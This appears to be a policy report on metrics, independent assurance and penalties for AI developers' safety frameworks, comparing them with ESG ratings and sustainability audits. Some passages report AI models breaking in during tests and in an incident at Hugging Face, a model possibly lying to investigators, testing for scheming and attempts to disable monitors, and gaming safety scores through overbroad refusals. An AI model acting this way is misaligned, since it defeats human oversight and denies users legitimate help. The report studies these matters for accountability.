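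| Risk estimates | Yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe | There are too few events to count |

Even process facts, which look easiest to standardize, need precise definitions. For "days of testing", one developer might report the 30 days it gave outsiders with an early version of a model that it then trained further, while another might report ten days with the version it released. A usable definition would be the number of calendar days between outside testers' first access to the final version and its release to anyone else outside the company. This would still leave out how many people were testing and what tools they had.

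Comparing companies on who can stop a launch raises a similar problem. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but its leadership can override the group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends ending. Recording only whether such a group exists would leave this out. It would be better to record who can stop a launch, who can overrule that decision, and whether the public would learn of an override.

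Metrics that involve a threshold are harder to compare. A regulator might want to count, for example, the models that have reached a dangerous level, or the days a developer then took to strengthen its safeguards. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that developers define these levels differently. Amazon had one threshold per risk, while OpenAI had two, "high" and "critical". Meta sometimes defined its thresholds by outcomes, while the others mainly used capabilities. Even within one framework, it was unclear whether two levels represented the same risk. A developer could report fewer dangerous models than its rivals only because it had set its thresholds higher.

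Test results have a clear unit, but two developers can get very different figures from the same test. If a model solves a hacking challenge in 20% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One developer could therefore report 20% and another 89% for equally capable models. The tools and time that a developer gives the model also affect the result.

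Tests also become less useful as models improve. The Future of Life Institute observes that in the first half of 2026 the most advanced systems increasingly scored close to the maximum on capability benchmarks. A test that every leading model passes can no longer rank them or show that any of them is safe. Outsiders can also rarely tell how much a model's score was raised by test questions that leaked into its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 developers adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

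Replacing a test that has become too easy helps distinguish new models from each other, but readers can no longer compare this year's model with last year's. Examiners could preserve some comparability by running both the old and the new test on the same models for a year, which would show how the two scales relate. This works only if they start before every model has reached the top score on the old test.

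### What an absence of catastrophes can prove

Readers ultimately care about the chance of a catastrophe, so a risk estimate would be the most useful measure. It is also the hardest to obtain, because a developer that has never caused a catastrophe can infer little about its risk from that record.

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

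(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean trials.

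The rule is useful when testers can easily run many trials. If 3,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards all fail, the success rate for attempts like those is probably below 0.1%. But if users make a million such attempts a year, a 0.1% success rate would still mean 1,000 successes. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so their attempts are neither independent nor much like the ones in the test.

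The rule is nearly useless for catastrophes. If each of the three years since the first framework counts as one trial, the absence of a catastrophe rules out only a yearly probability above 63%. (This figure uses the exact formula because the approximation fails when *n* is small.) Demonstrating a yearly probability below 1%, the limit in Stelling and colleagues' example, would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would change within a year.

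Aviation has a much stricter limit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the industry accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to confirm this from experience alone. Instead, they estimate the risk from how often each part fails and how many parts would have to fail together. AI developers can't yet do this because they don't have comparable knowledge of a model's parts, and because an attacker can deliberately make several safeguards fail at once.

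A more practical approach is to count near misses, which happen often enough to calculate a rate. For example, Anthropic initially found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Even this figure depends on which runs are counted, since the search missed some relevant runs and most runs may have offered no opportunity for a break-in. Two developers would have to agree on what counts as a run and as a break-in before a reader could compare their rates.

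### How far the AI indices agree

Researchers already compare developers, although there are no agreed metrics. Wan and colleagues' index, now in its third edition, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency, covering how they build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

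The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers had since added companies and, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes, changed the criteria. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the drop in the average, or of Meta's fall from 60 to 31, came from companies becoming less open. Some of the decline was real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

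The scores also depend on how much a company cooperates. Wan and colleagues asked companies to submit their own reports, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. Companies that submitted a report scored considerably higher. It is reasonable for a transparency index to reward cooperation, but this makes the score a poor guide to safety.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what developers do, with 37 indicators on subjects such as testing, whistleblowing and preparation for extreme risks. Eight companies appear in both indices, and the table ranks them only against each other.

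| Company | Overall grade, AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Rank in that index | Rank in the transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | C | 2 | 3 |
| Google | C | 3 | 2 |
| Meta | D+ | 4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | D− | 5 | 6 |
| xAI | F | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | F | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | F | 8 | 7 |

The rank correlation is 0.79, higher than the 0.54 for ESG ratings. With only eight companies, the figure is very uncertain, and moving one company several places would change it a lot. DeepSeek's ranks differ the most, at fourth for transparency and seventh for safety, mostly because the two rankings cover different things. A developer can explain how it built a model and release its weights without having a safety framework, and DeepSeek has not published one.

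The agreement is also less reassuring than it would be if the two indices were independent. Both rely mainly on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. For safety frameworks, it used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their scoring. Both indices put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but that may only be because they apply the same criteria to the same documents.

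The institute keeps its seven reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot test how consistently the reviewers graded. Publishing the grades without names would help. The organizations behind the two indices could also compare their assessments of subjects that both cover, such as outside testing, whistleblower protection and rewards for finding flaws. As with ESG ratings, this would separate disagreements about what matters from disagreements about the facts.

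The Partnership on AI is more cautious. Its July 2026 draft, for any company that develops or uses AI, sets no fixed metrics. It suggests what companies might disclose about governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, but leaves them to judge which figures would help readers make decisions. The Partnership's stated reasons are that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many of AI's effects are "not suited to numeric measurement".

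That is a good reason not to require a single risk score, but a weaker reason to leave every figure to the company, since a developer that chooses its own metrics can choose flattering ones. A standard could already define the answers to some of the draft's own questions, such as who has ultimate authority over AI and what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses.

### When a metric becomes a target

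Once a figure matters, companies have a reason to improve the figure instead of what it measures. Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive whose pay depends on one ESG rating might "hit the target" but "miss the point". An AI developer could meet a minimum testing period by leaving a finished model idle for a month. It could raise a safety score by training the model to refuse anything that resembles a test question, including harmless requests from biology students.

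Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed standardising ESG ratings, arguing that it would lock in an imperfect measure, encourage companies to manipulate it and remove the incentive to develop a better one. The objection is stronger for AI, where a test may stop being useful within months.

Having no standard metrics also has drawbacks. When rating agencies disagree, companies get mixed signals about what to improve and may do less. Rankings may also give companies little reason to improve. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the transparency index all scored near the middle, and Wan and colleagues infer that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

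The best reply to the objection is to standardise the facts that companies disclose and leave the interpretation open. Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, favours common disclosures but thinks that regulating how analysts interpret them could hinder innovation. ESG ratings can't be checked against a single outcome, the way credit ratings can be checked against defaults. The 2022 study also suggested requiring agencies to sort their data into common categories, so that investors could see where two ratings differ and replace one agency's figures with another's.

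For AI, standard definitions work best for facts about process. A regulator could define how developers report when testers had access, who had authority, and how long it took to report an incident after discovering it. Each index could then decide how much these facts matter. A developer could still game the dates, but readers would see them alongside the version tested and the testers' names.

Test results need a different compromise, because developers may optimise for a public test even if nobody ranks the results. Regulators could standardise how developers describe a test: the number of attempts, the tools the model had, who ran it and any known overlap with the training data. Testers could then still change the questions and keep some secret. For risk estimates, developers could at least use the same definition of harm and time period, so that readers could see when two developers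 disagree about the probability of harm.

Figures that follow shared definitions can still be false. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful because it could not independently verify their claims.

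## Independent assurance: what auditors check and who pays them

Outside readers have to take a company's figures on trust, but an assurer can ask to see the records behind them. Most large companies already buy some assurance for their sustainability reports. How useful that assurance is to readers depends on how much the assurer agreed to check and whether it can afford to lose a client by reporting bad news.

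### An engagement from start to finish

Suppose a mining company reports 120 injuries for the year and hires a firm to assure that figure. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes global standards for this work, lists the stages of an engagement in its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025). At the mine, they would go roughly as follows:

1. The firm and the company agree on the scope, which could be the whole sustainability report or only the injury figure. The firm gives no assurance on anything outside the scope.
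2. The firm checks that the company has suitable criteria, meaning rules for what to report and how. Here it needs a definition of an injury, such as any accident that costs a worker at least one shift. Without a definition there is no right answer, so the firm should decline the job.
3. The firm works out where the figure is most likely to be wrong. If managers' bonuses depend on safety, for instance, they may have left injuries out.
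4. It gathers evidence. It compares some of the 120 reported injuries with medical records, and it searches clinic logs and insurance claims for injuries that the company did not count.
5. It considers whether any errors are material and writes its conclusion.

An assurer who starts from the report can find errors only in what the company included. To find an omission, the assurer has to start from another record, such as the clinic logs. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the IAASB says that a misstatement can consist of omitted information, so assurers should look for both kinds of error. Some apparently did not, since most of the A+ reports that Boiral studied had passed an outside check and still omitted serious events.

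A clean conclusion is a judgment about the company's report, not its conduct, so a mine with a terrible safety record can get one by reporting that record fairly. The assurer also does not normally give a view on whether the company's internal controls work, which is what a reader of an AI safety framework would most want to know.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) shows how reports at the two levels of assurance differ in wording and in the work auditors do to support them.

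| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the report is not fairly presented | "In our opinion, the accompanying Sustainability Report is fairly presented, in all material respects" |
| Where the assurer looks for risks | In each disclosure as a whole, such as the injury figure | In each claim within a disclosure, such as the claim that the injury figure is complete |
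| Amount of work | Less, and partly of a different kind | More |
| Equivalent for financial accounts | A review | An audit |

The amount of work matters because an assurer who checks only a few records can easily miss errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the mine's injury records are wrong and the assurer picks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 records and 95% for 60. An assurer who checked 10 records and found no errors could truthfully write that nothing had come to its attention, but the reader would learn little about whether the records were accurate. A real assurer would also interview staff and look for odd trends.

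In a limited assurance report, the assurer warns readers that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance report. The assurer must also summarise the work done, so a careful reader can judge how far to rely on the conclusion.

### A new standard and a European retreat

The IAASB's new standard for limited and reasonable assurance, ISSA 5000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. Assurers can use it with any reporting rules that produce relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable information. They need not be accountants, but they must follow an ethics code with independence rules and belong to a firm with a quality management system, or meet requirements that are at least as demanding. Governments decide whether to make assurance compulsory, and at which level.

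In January 2025 the IAASB reported that most jurisdictions introducing compulsory assurance were starting with limited assurance and planned to move to reasonable assurance later. The EU had a similar plan but dropped it in the Omnibus I Directive, published on 26 February 2026 (Linklaters, *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU*, 2026). Companies that still have to report need limited assurance, but the requirement will no longer rise to reasonable assurance (Arthur Cox, *Omnibus I Directive published*). The European Commission has until 1 July 2027 to adopt a standard for limited assurance (Accountancy Europe, *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet*, 2026).

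Lawmakers who set a low requirement and plan to raise it later have to win the political argument twice. Anyone who proposes light audits of AI developers as a first step should expect the same difficulty.

### Better reports, or only more trusted ones

Researchers can more easily show that assurance makes readers trust a report than that it improves the report. In an experiment described in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009), MBA students read a sustainability report with different assurance statements or with none. They found the information more reliable when it came with assurance, and were most confident when a leading accounting firm had given reasonable assurance. The quality of the company's disclosures was the same in every version, so the experiment shows that assurance can raise a report's credibility without improving its disclosures.

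In studies of real reports, differences between assured and unassured reports may partly reflect differences between the companies, because companies choose whether to buy assurance. *Assurance on Sustainability Reports* (Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua, 2009) examined 2,113 companies in 31 countries that published reports between 2002 and 2004, and found that those with more need to make their reports credible were more likely to pay for assurance.

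*Evidence of assurance enhancing the quality of voluntary environmental disclosures* (Moroney, Windsor and Aw, 2012) compared companies with and without assurance among the 500 largest listed in Australia. Those with assurance scored higher on an index of disclosure quality, whether the assurer was an accountant or a consultant. But assurance may not explain the difference, because a company that takes reporting seriously may both write a fuller report and hire an assurer. A fuller report also isn't necessarily more accurate.

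Corrections are better evidence that assurers find mistakes. Ballou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate social responsibility assurance and reporting quality*, found that companies with assurance were more likely to restate figures from earlier reports. Hiring an assurer probably does not cause companies to make more mistakes, so the most likely explanation is that the assurer noticed existing ones. On this evidence, assurance improves some of the figures companies choose to publish, but these studies do not show that it makes companies disclose damaging events or behave better.

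### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when that reason disappears, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an environmental audit every year, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of similar size. One group kept the usual system. For the other, they made four changes:

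- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy, as measured by the repeat visits.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

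An example with invented figures shows how random assignment and re-checking support each other. Suppose a favourable report raises an auditor's chance of keeping a $10,000 client from 40% to 90%. A false favourable report is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 to the auditor. If one report in ten is re-checked, the penalty for a false one must exceed $5,000 ÷ 0.1 = $50,000 to outweigh that gain. Random assignment removes the gain, because the report no longer affects whether the auditor keeps the client, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

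The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the researchers could largely rule out that the new system had simply attracted more honest people.

Success was easier in Gujarat than it would be in AI for two reasons. An engineer could re-measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. The regulator could also close a plant that exceeded the limit, so an honest report had consequences.

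### Three things an AI auditor could check

An AI auditor could be asked to do three quite different jobs, and each needs its own criteria.

| Question | What the auditor compares with what | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Is the framework adequate? | The framework with an outside standard for acceptable risk | There is no agreed standard |
| Did the developer follow it? | The developer's records with its framework | Many clauses are too vague to break |
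| Are its claims about a model true? | The claims with the auditor's own tests and the developer's data | The auditor needs deep access and rare skills |

A compliance audit is the closest to ordinary assurance, because the auditor takes the criteria from the developer's framework. It is also the easiest audit for an unsafe developer to pass, since a developer can fully comply with a framework that has weak requirements. Publishing an audit plan in advance would at least show readers which clauses the auditor considered specific enough to test.

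Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on claims about models. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (secretly working against their developers), wants evaluators to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results. If a developer claimed that its monitoring system catches 99% of attempts to disable it, an evaluator could make such attempts and count how many the system caught. The developer would first have to make a precise claim, which would be an improvement on many current frameworks.

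Adequacy is much harder to judge. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* points out that leading experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction and how to make very capable systems safe, and argues that developers should therefore have to prove their work safe before they continue. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust an auditor who certifies a framework as adequate. It is a weaker objection to checking whether a developer ran the tests it said it ran, because that doesn't require experts to agree on either question.

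### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such audits. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

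Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor does | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Looks mainly at one system and relies heavily on what the company provides | A baseline for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
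| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale measures how far the auditor has to trust the company, which limited and reasonable assurance do not make explicit. That suits AI, where the developer controls the model, the computers it runs on and most of the records. AAL-1 is the highest level anyone now reaches, so other developers can meet the baseline by matching the leaders. Even an AAL-2 audit could miss a determined deception, and readers should not treat it as equivalent to a financial audit.

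Many of those who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that evaluate AI systems, insure them or promote auditing, so they could gain from a larger market. But they list the danger that audits become a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems, and they want a non-profit body to audit the auditors, with standards that the government approves.

### Reviews that have taken place

Outsiders have reviewed individual claims and incidents more often than compliance with a whole framework. In October 2025, for example, METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument. The review was useful to readers partly because it included these disagreements, which a one-line assurance statement would have left out.

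Compliance reviews have a shorter record. Anthropic itself reported its late evaluations in 2024. Under its policy at the time, it promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year, but only to check whether it had followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a test took place on time without assessing the quality of the test.

The largest outside inquiry so far followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, used an estimated $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run its models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) adds that the work took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 AI agents,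 which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. His candour makes the findings more useful, since readers know which parts to doubt. But OpenAI, the company under investigation, also supplied the AI model that served as the main investigator and paid to run it. No financial regulator would accept that arrangement.

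### California's two laws

In September 2026 California passed two laws on who may do this work. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that the agency recognises as expert. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not oblige anyone to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

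The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the law's main rules. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove auditors who break the rules. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the independence and reporting duties if they meet certain conditions, and their own state board investigates complaints about them.

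Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Newsom brought the work forward in *Executive Order N-9-26*.

| Task for the agency | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the registry of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

An early version of SB 813 offered some legal protection to developers who volunteered for certification. If a model certified by an approved body hurt someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed this presumption, and in the final law an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

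They were probably right, given how readily some judges accepted employers' harassment policies without examining them. Judges might have accepted a lenient auditor's certificate in the same way. The drawback is that a developer now has less reason to hire a verification organisation.

Compulsory audits would remove that weakness. The executive order asked the agency to consider placing verification organisations inside large developers and having someone independently verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The recommendations that the Governor of California released in November would make testing and verification compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, with the state setting the baseline standards.

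Having the state set the standards matters as much as making the audits compulsory. Under the idea in the September order, each verification organisation would have decided which standards were adequate, so a developer could have looked for one with lenient standards. State standards would also give auditors a basis for judging whether a framework is adequate. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the proposals depend on his successor and the legislature.

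### Who is independent enough

SB 813 lets verification organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out bonuses for favourable reports, but it does little about the problem in Gujarat, where auditors had a reason to report favourably even without a bonus because the plant could hire someone else the next year.

Evaluators have proposed stricter conditions for themselves. In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum says that evaluators who work inside AI companies should not belong to frontier AI companies or do other significant business with them, and should keep full editorial control. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed the letter by October.

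Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued that the Forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through donors and staff who move between the two. The chief executive of one member, for instance, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. After some of those involved pointed him to the Forum's longer independence standard, he replied with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He complained that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop evaluators from being lenient to secure future access.

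Rules can prevent some conflicts of interest. AB 1405 forbids auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version also barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators replaced those fixed periods with a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. Fixed periods are easier to enforce, and Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in either direction between auditor and client.

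Some former employees will still be needed, because few other people know how a frontier developer works. Rules about jobs also don't remove the incentive that Bak-Coleman describes around future access. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to return can lose that access even if the developer doesn't pay them. Only a legal right of access would stop the developer from deciding who returns.

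California could go further and copy Gujarat's audit system. Each large developer would pay a fee into a state pool, and the state would assign an auditor at random and pay it from the pool. A second team would repeat a random sample of the tests. This would work better for claims about models, where two teams can run the same test and compare results, than for judgements about adequacy, where two honest auditors might disagree. Random assignment would also require several organisations able to do each job.

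### Secrets, scarce auditors and models that change

Developers reasonably worry that giving auditors a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Under a strict confidentiality agreement, a few members of an audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shorter one.

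A developer could use security as an excuse to remove embarrassing findings. Under SB 813, a verification organisation that redacts anything in the annual report it must send to the state has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security permits, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule would suit the audits themselves.

A shortage of auditors is harder to fix. According to The Next Web, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said after the Hugging Face inquiry that the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time". Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors by speciality and letting several organisations work together when none has all the skills. There are far fewer frontier developers than companies that need assurance for sustainability reports, which limits the demand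 for auditors. But losing one of so few clients would hurt an auditor badly, and that makes the payment problem worse.

AI tools can help the available staff review more evidence if people check the tools' work. An investigator could use a rival developer's model to read the evidence, then check a random sample by hand. If a large sample contained no mistakes, that would suggest ordinary errors are rare, but the sample could still miss a single message that the model had a reason to hide.

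Sustainability assurance helps least with the speed of change, because a sustainability report covers a year that has already ended, while a developer can alter a model the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

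Evaluators who work inside the company could notice changes as they happen. According to Apollo Research, frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Access only gives evaluators the opportunity to collect evidence, a distinction Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may also start to adopt their views.

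The nuclear industry has long used this arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and rotates them after a limited number of years. Plant owners pay most of the cost through fees to the Commission, but they cannot choose their inspectors or refuse to have them back.

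## Penalties for broken promises and the incentive to promise less

An inspector or auditor can establish that a company has broken its own rules, but someone still has to penalize it. The obvious remedy is a fine for breaking a published promise. A company can avoid the fine by keeping its promises, as lawmakers intend, or by publishing weaker ones.

### When a promise stops being worth making

Suppose a specific promise, such as a date for finishing a safety test, gives a developer a reputational benefit worth 5 units. There is a 20% chance that the developer breaks the promise and someone proves it. If the fine is 10 units, the promise is worth 5 − (0.2 × 10) = 3, so the developer makes it. If the fine is 40, the promise is worth 5 − (0.2 × 40) = −3, so the developer is better off promising nothing specific. The developer gains from making the promise only if the fine is below 25.

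This assumes that the developer can't reduce the 20% chance of a proven breach. If it can cut that chance to 5% by taking more care, its best choice depends on how much the extra care costs.

| Developer's choice | Fine of 10 | Fine of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise, with no extra care | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Promise, with care that costs 2 | 5 − 2 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 |
| Promise, with care that costs 4 | 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 5 − 4 − 2 = −1 |
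| No specific promise | 0 | 0 |

With the low fine, the developer makes the promise but takes no extra care. With the high fine, it makes the promise and takes care if care costs 2, but makes no promise if care costs 4. Heavy fines therefore improve conduct when promises are cheap to keep, but lead developers to promise less when promises are expensive to keep. A promise to pause training is very expensive to keep and is one of the promises outsiders care about most.

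Better auditing has the same side effect as a bigger fine. If audits raised the chance of a proven breach from 20% to 60%, a careless promise would be worth 5 − (0.6 × 10) = −1, even with the fine at 10.

Lawmakers can change the result by making the promise compulsory. If leaving it out always costs 10, a developer facing the fine of 40 will make the promise and spend 4 on care. That choice is worth −1, compared with −3 for promising without spending on care and −10 for leaving the promise out.

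### Greenwashing cases

In the best-known greenwashing case, Volkswagen advertised its diesel cars in the United States as clean, although their software fully switched on the pollution controls only during official tests. Anyone with the right instrument could check the claim. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle claims by regulators and owners. Most of the money was for buying back cars and compensating owners, so the total is a poor guide to the penalty for misleading advertising alone.

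The case of DWS, a German fund manager, is smaller but closer to that of an AI framework. DWS had a written policy on using ESG information in its investments and told clients it followed the policy. In 2021 its former head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, said publicly that the company had exaggerated. In 2023 DWS paid $19 million to settle SEC charges that it had not adequately carried out parts of the policy. Frankfurt prosecutors fined it another €25 million in 2025, partly over marketing claims such as ESG being part of its "DNA", which shows that vague wording does not always protect a company.

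### Ethics codes as aspirations

Vague wording gives more protection in American fraud suits. In 2010 Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard after an inquiry found that he had broken the company's ethics code. Shareholders sued the company, claiming it had misled them by promoting the code while its chief executive ignored it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017. It held that a code is "inherently aspirational" and expresses what the company thinks its staff ought to do, without implying that they always do it. The court also noted that SEC rules required Hewlett-Packard to publish the code.

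Another appeals court reached a similar result in 2019 in a case against the health insurer Cigna. The company had said it was committed to following the rules, and regulators later penalised it for serious breaches. The court treated its general statements about integrity as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

In one exception, a New York judge let investors sue Petrobras in 2015 over similar statements, because they alleged that the company had used the statements to reassure the public about its integrity during a corruption scandal. But a lawyer who read the three cases would still advise a client to keep its code general and not to cite it in a crisis.

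The courts had a sensible reason for not enforcing ethics codes, at least through investors' fraud claims. If every breach of a code were fraud, a company with a strict code would face more lawsuits than a company with a weak one, so companies would have an incentive to promise less.

### Weaker codes and quieter targets

The duty to disclose waivers of ethics codes gave companies a reason to weaken the codes. The "hydraulic" theory of disclosure, described in a post on Truth on the Market, had predicted this. Under the theory, executives would have the same conflicts of interest as before, or worse ones, while shareholders would hear about fewer of them.

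Rodrigues and Stegemoller thought the weak codes they later found might be illegal. The post called that a stretch and described the codes as a predictable result of a badly designed rule.

But he admitted that the study did not confirm his prediction, because it had no earlier codes for comparison. A proper test would compare the same companies' codes from 2001 and 2005, ideally alongside those of companies that the rule did not cover. Without that comparison, the Section 406 evidence is consistent with the idea that penalties lead companies to promise less, but does not establish it.

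Some companies keep their environmental goals or achievements quiet, a practice called greenhushing. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 large companies, and nearly a quarter said they would not publicise their science-based targets beyond the minimum required. In a 2017 study of small tourism businesses in England's Peak District, Xavier Font and colleagues found that the businesses mentioned only about 30% of their sustainability practices to customers on their websites.

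Fear of punishment is only one possible reason for greenhushing. The tourism businesses mostly worried about putting off guests, and an American company might keep quiet to avoid political attacks. South Pole also has an interest in the subject because it sells climate services. Greenhushing also differs from weakening an ethics code, which gives staff more freedom. A company that hides a target may still meet it, so the loss is mainly to outsiders, who cannot check a target they have never seen.

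### What SB 53 punishes

California's SB 53 lets the state enforce developers' own promises. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. According to the California Legislature's summary, a large developer can be fined for making a banned statement, failing to publish or send a required document, or breaking its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

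According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted developers' good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

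SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but does not explain how to count violations, which could matter more than the cap. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, commits the company to assigning each new model a risk tier in each of four categories. If OpenAI failed to do so for three models, a court could find one violation because the company ignored a single rule, three violations, one for each model, or twelve, one for each missing tier. The maximum penalty would be $1 million, $3 million or $12 million, respectively.

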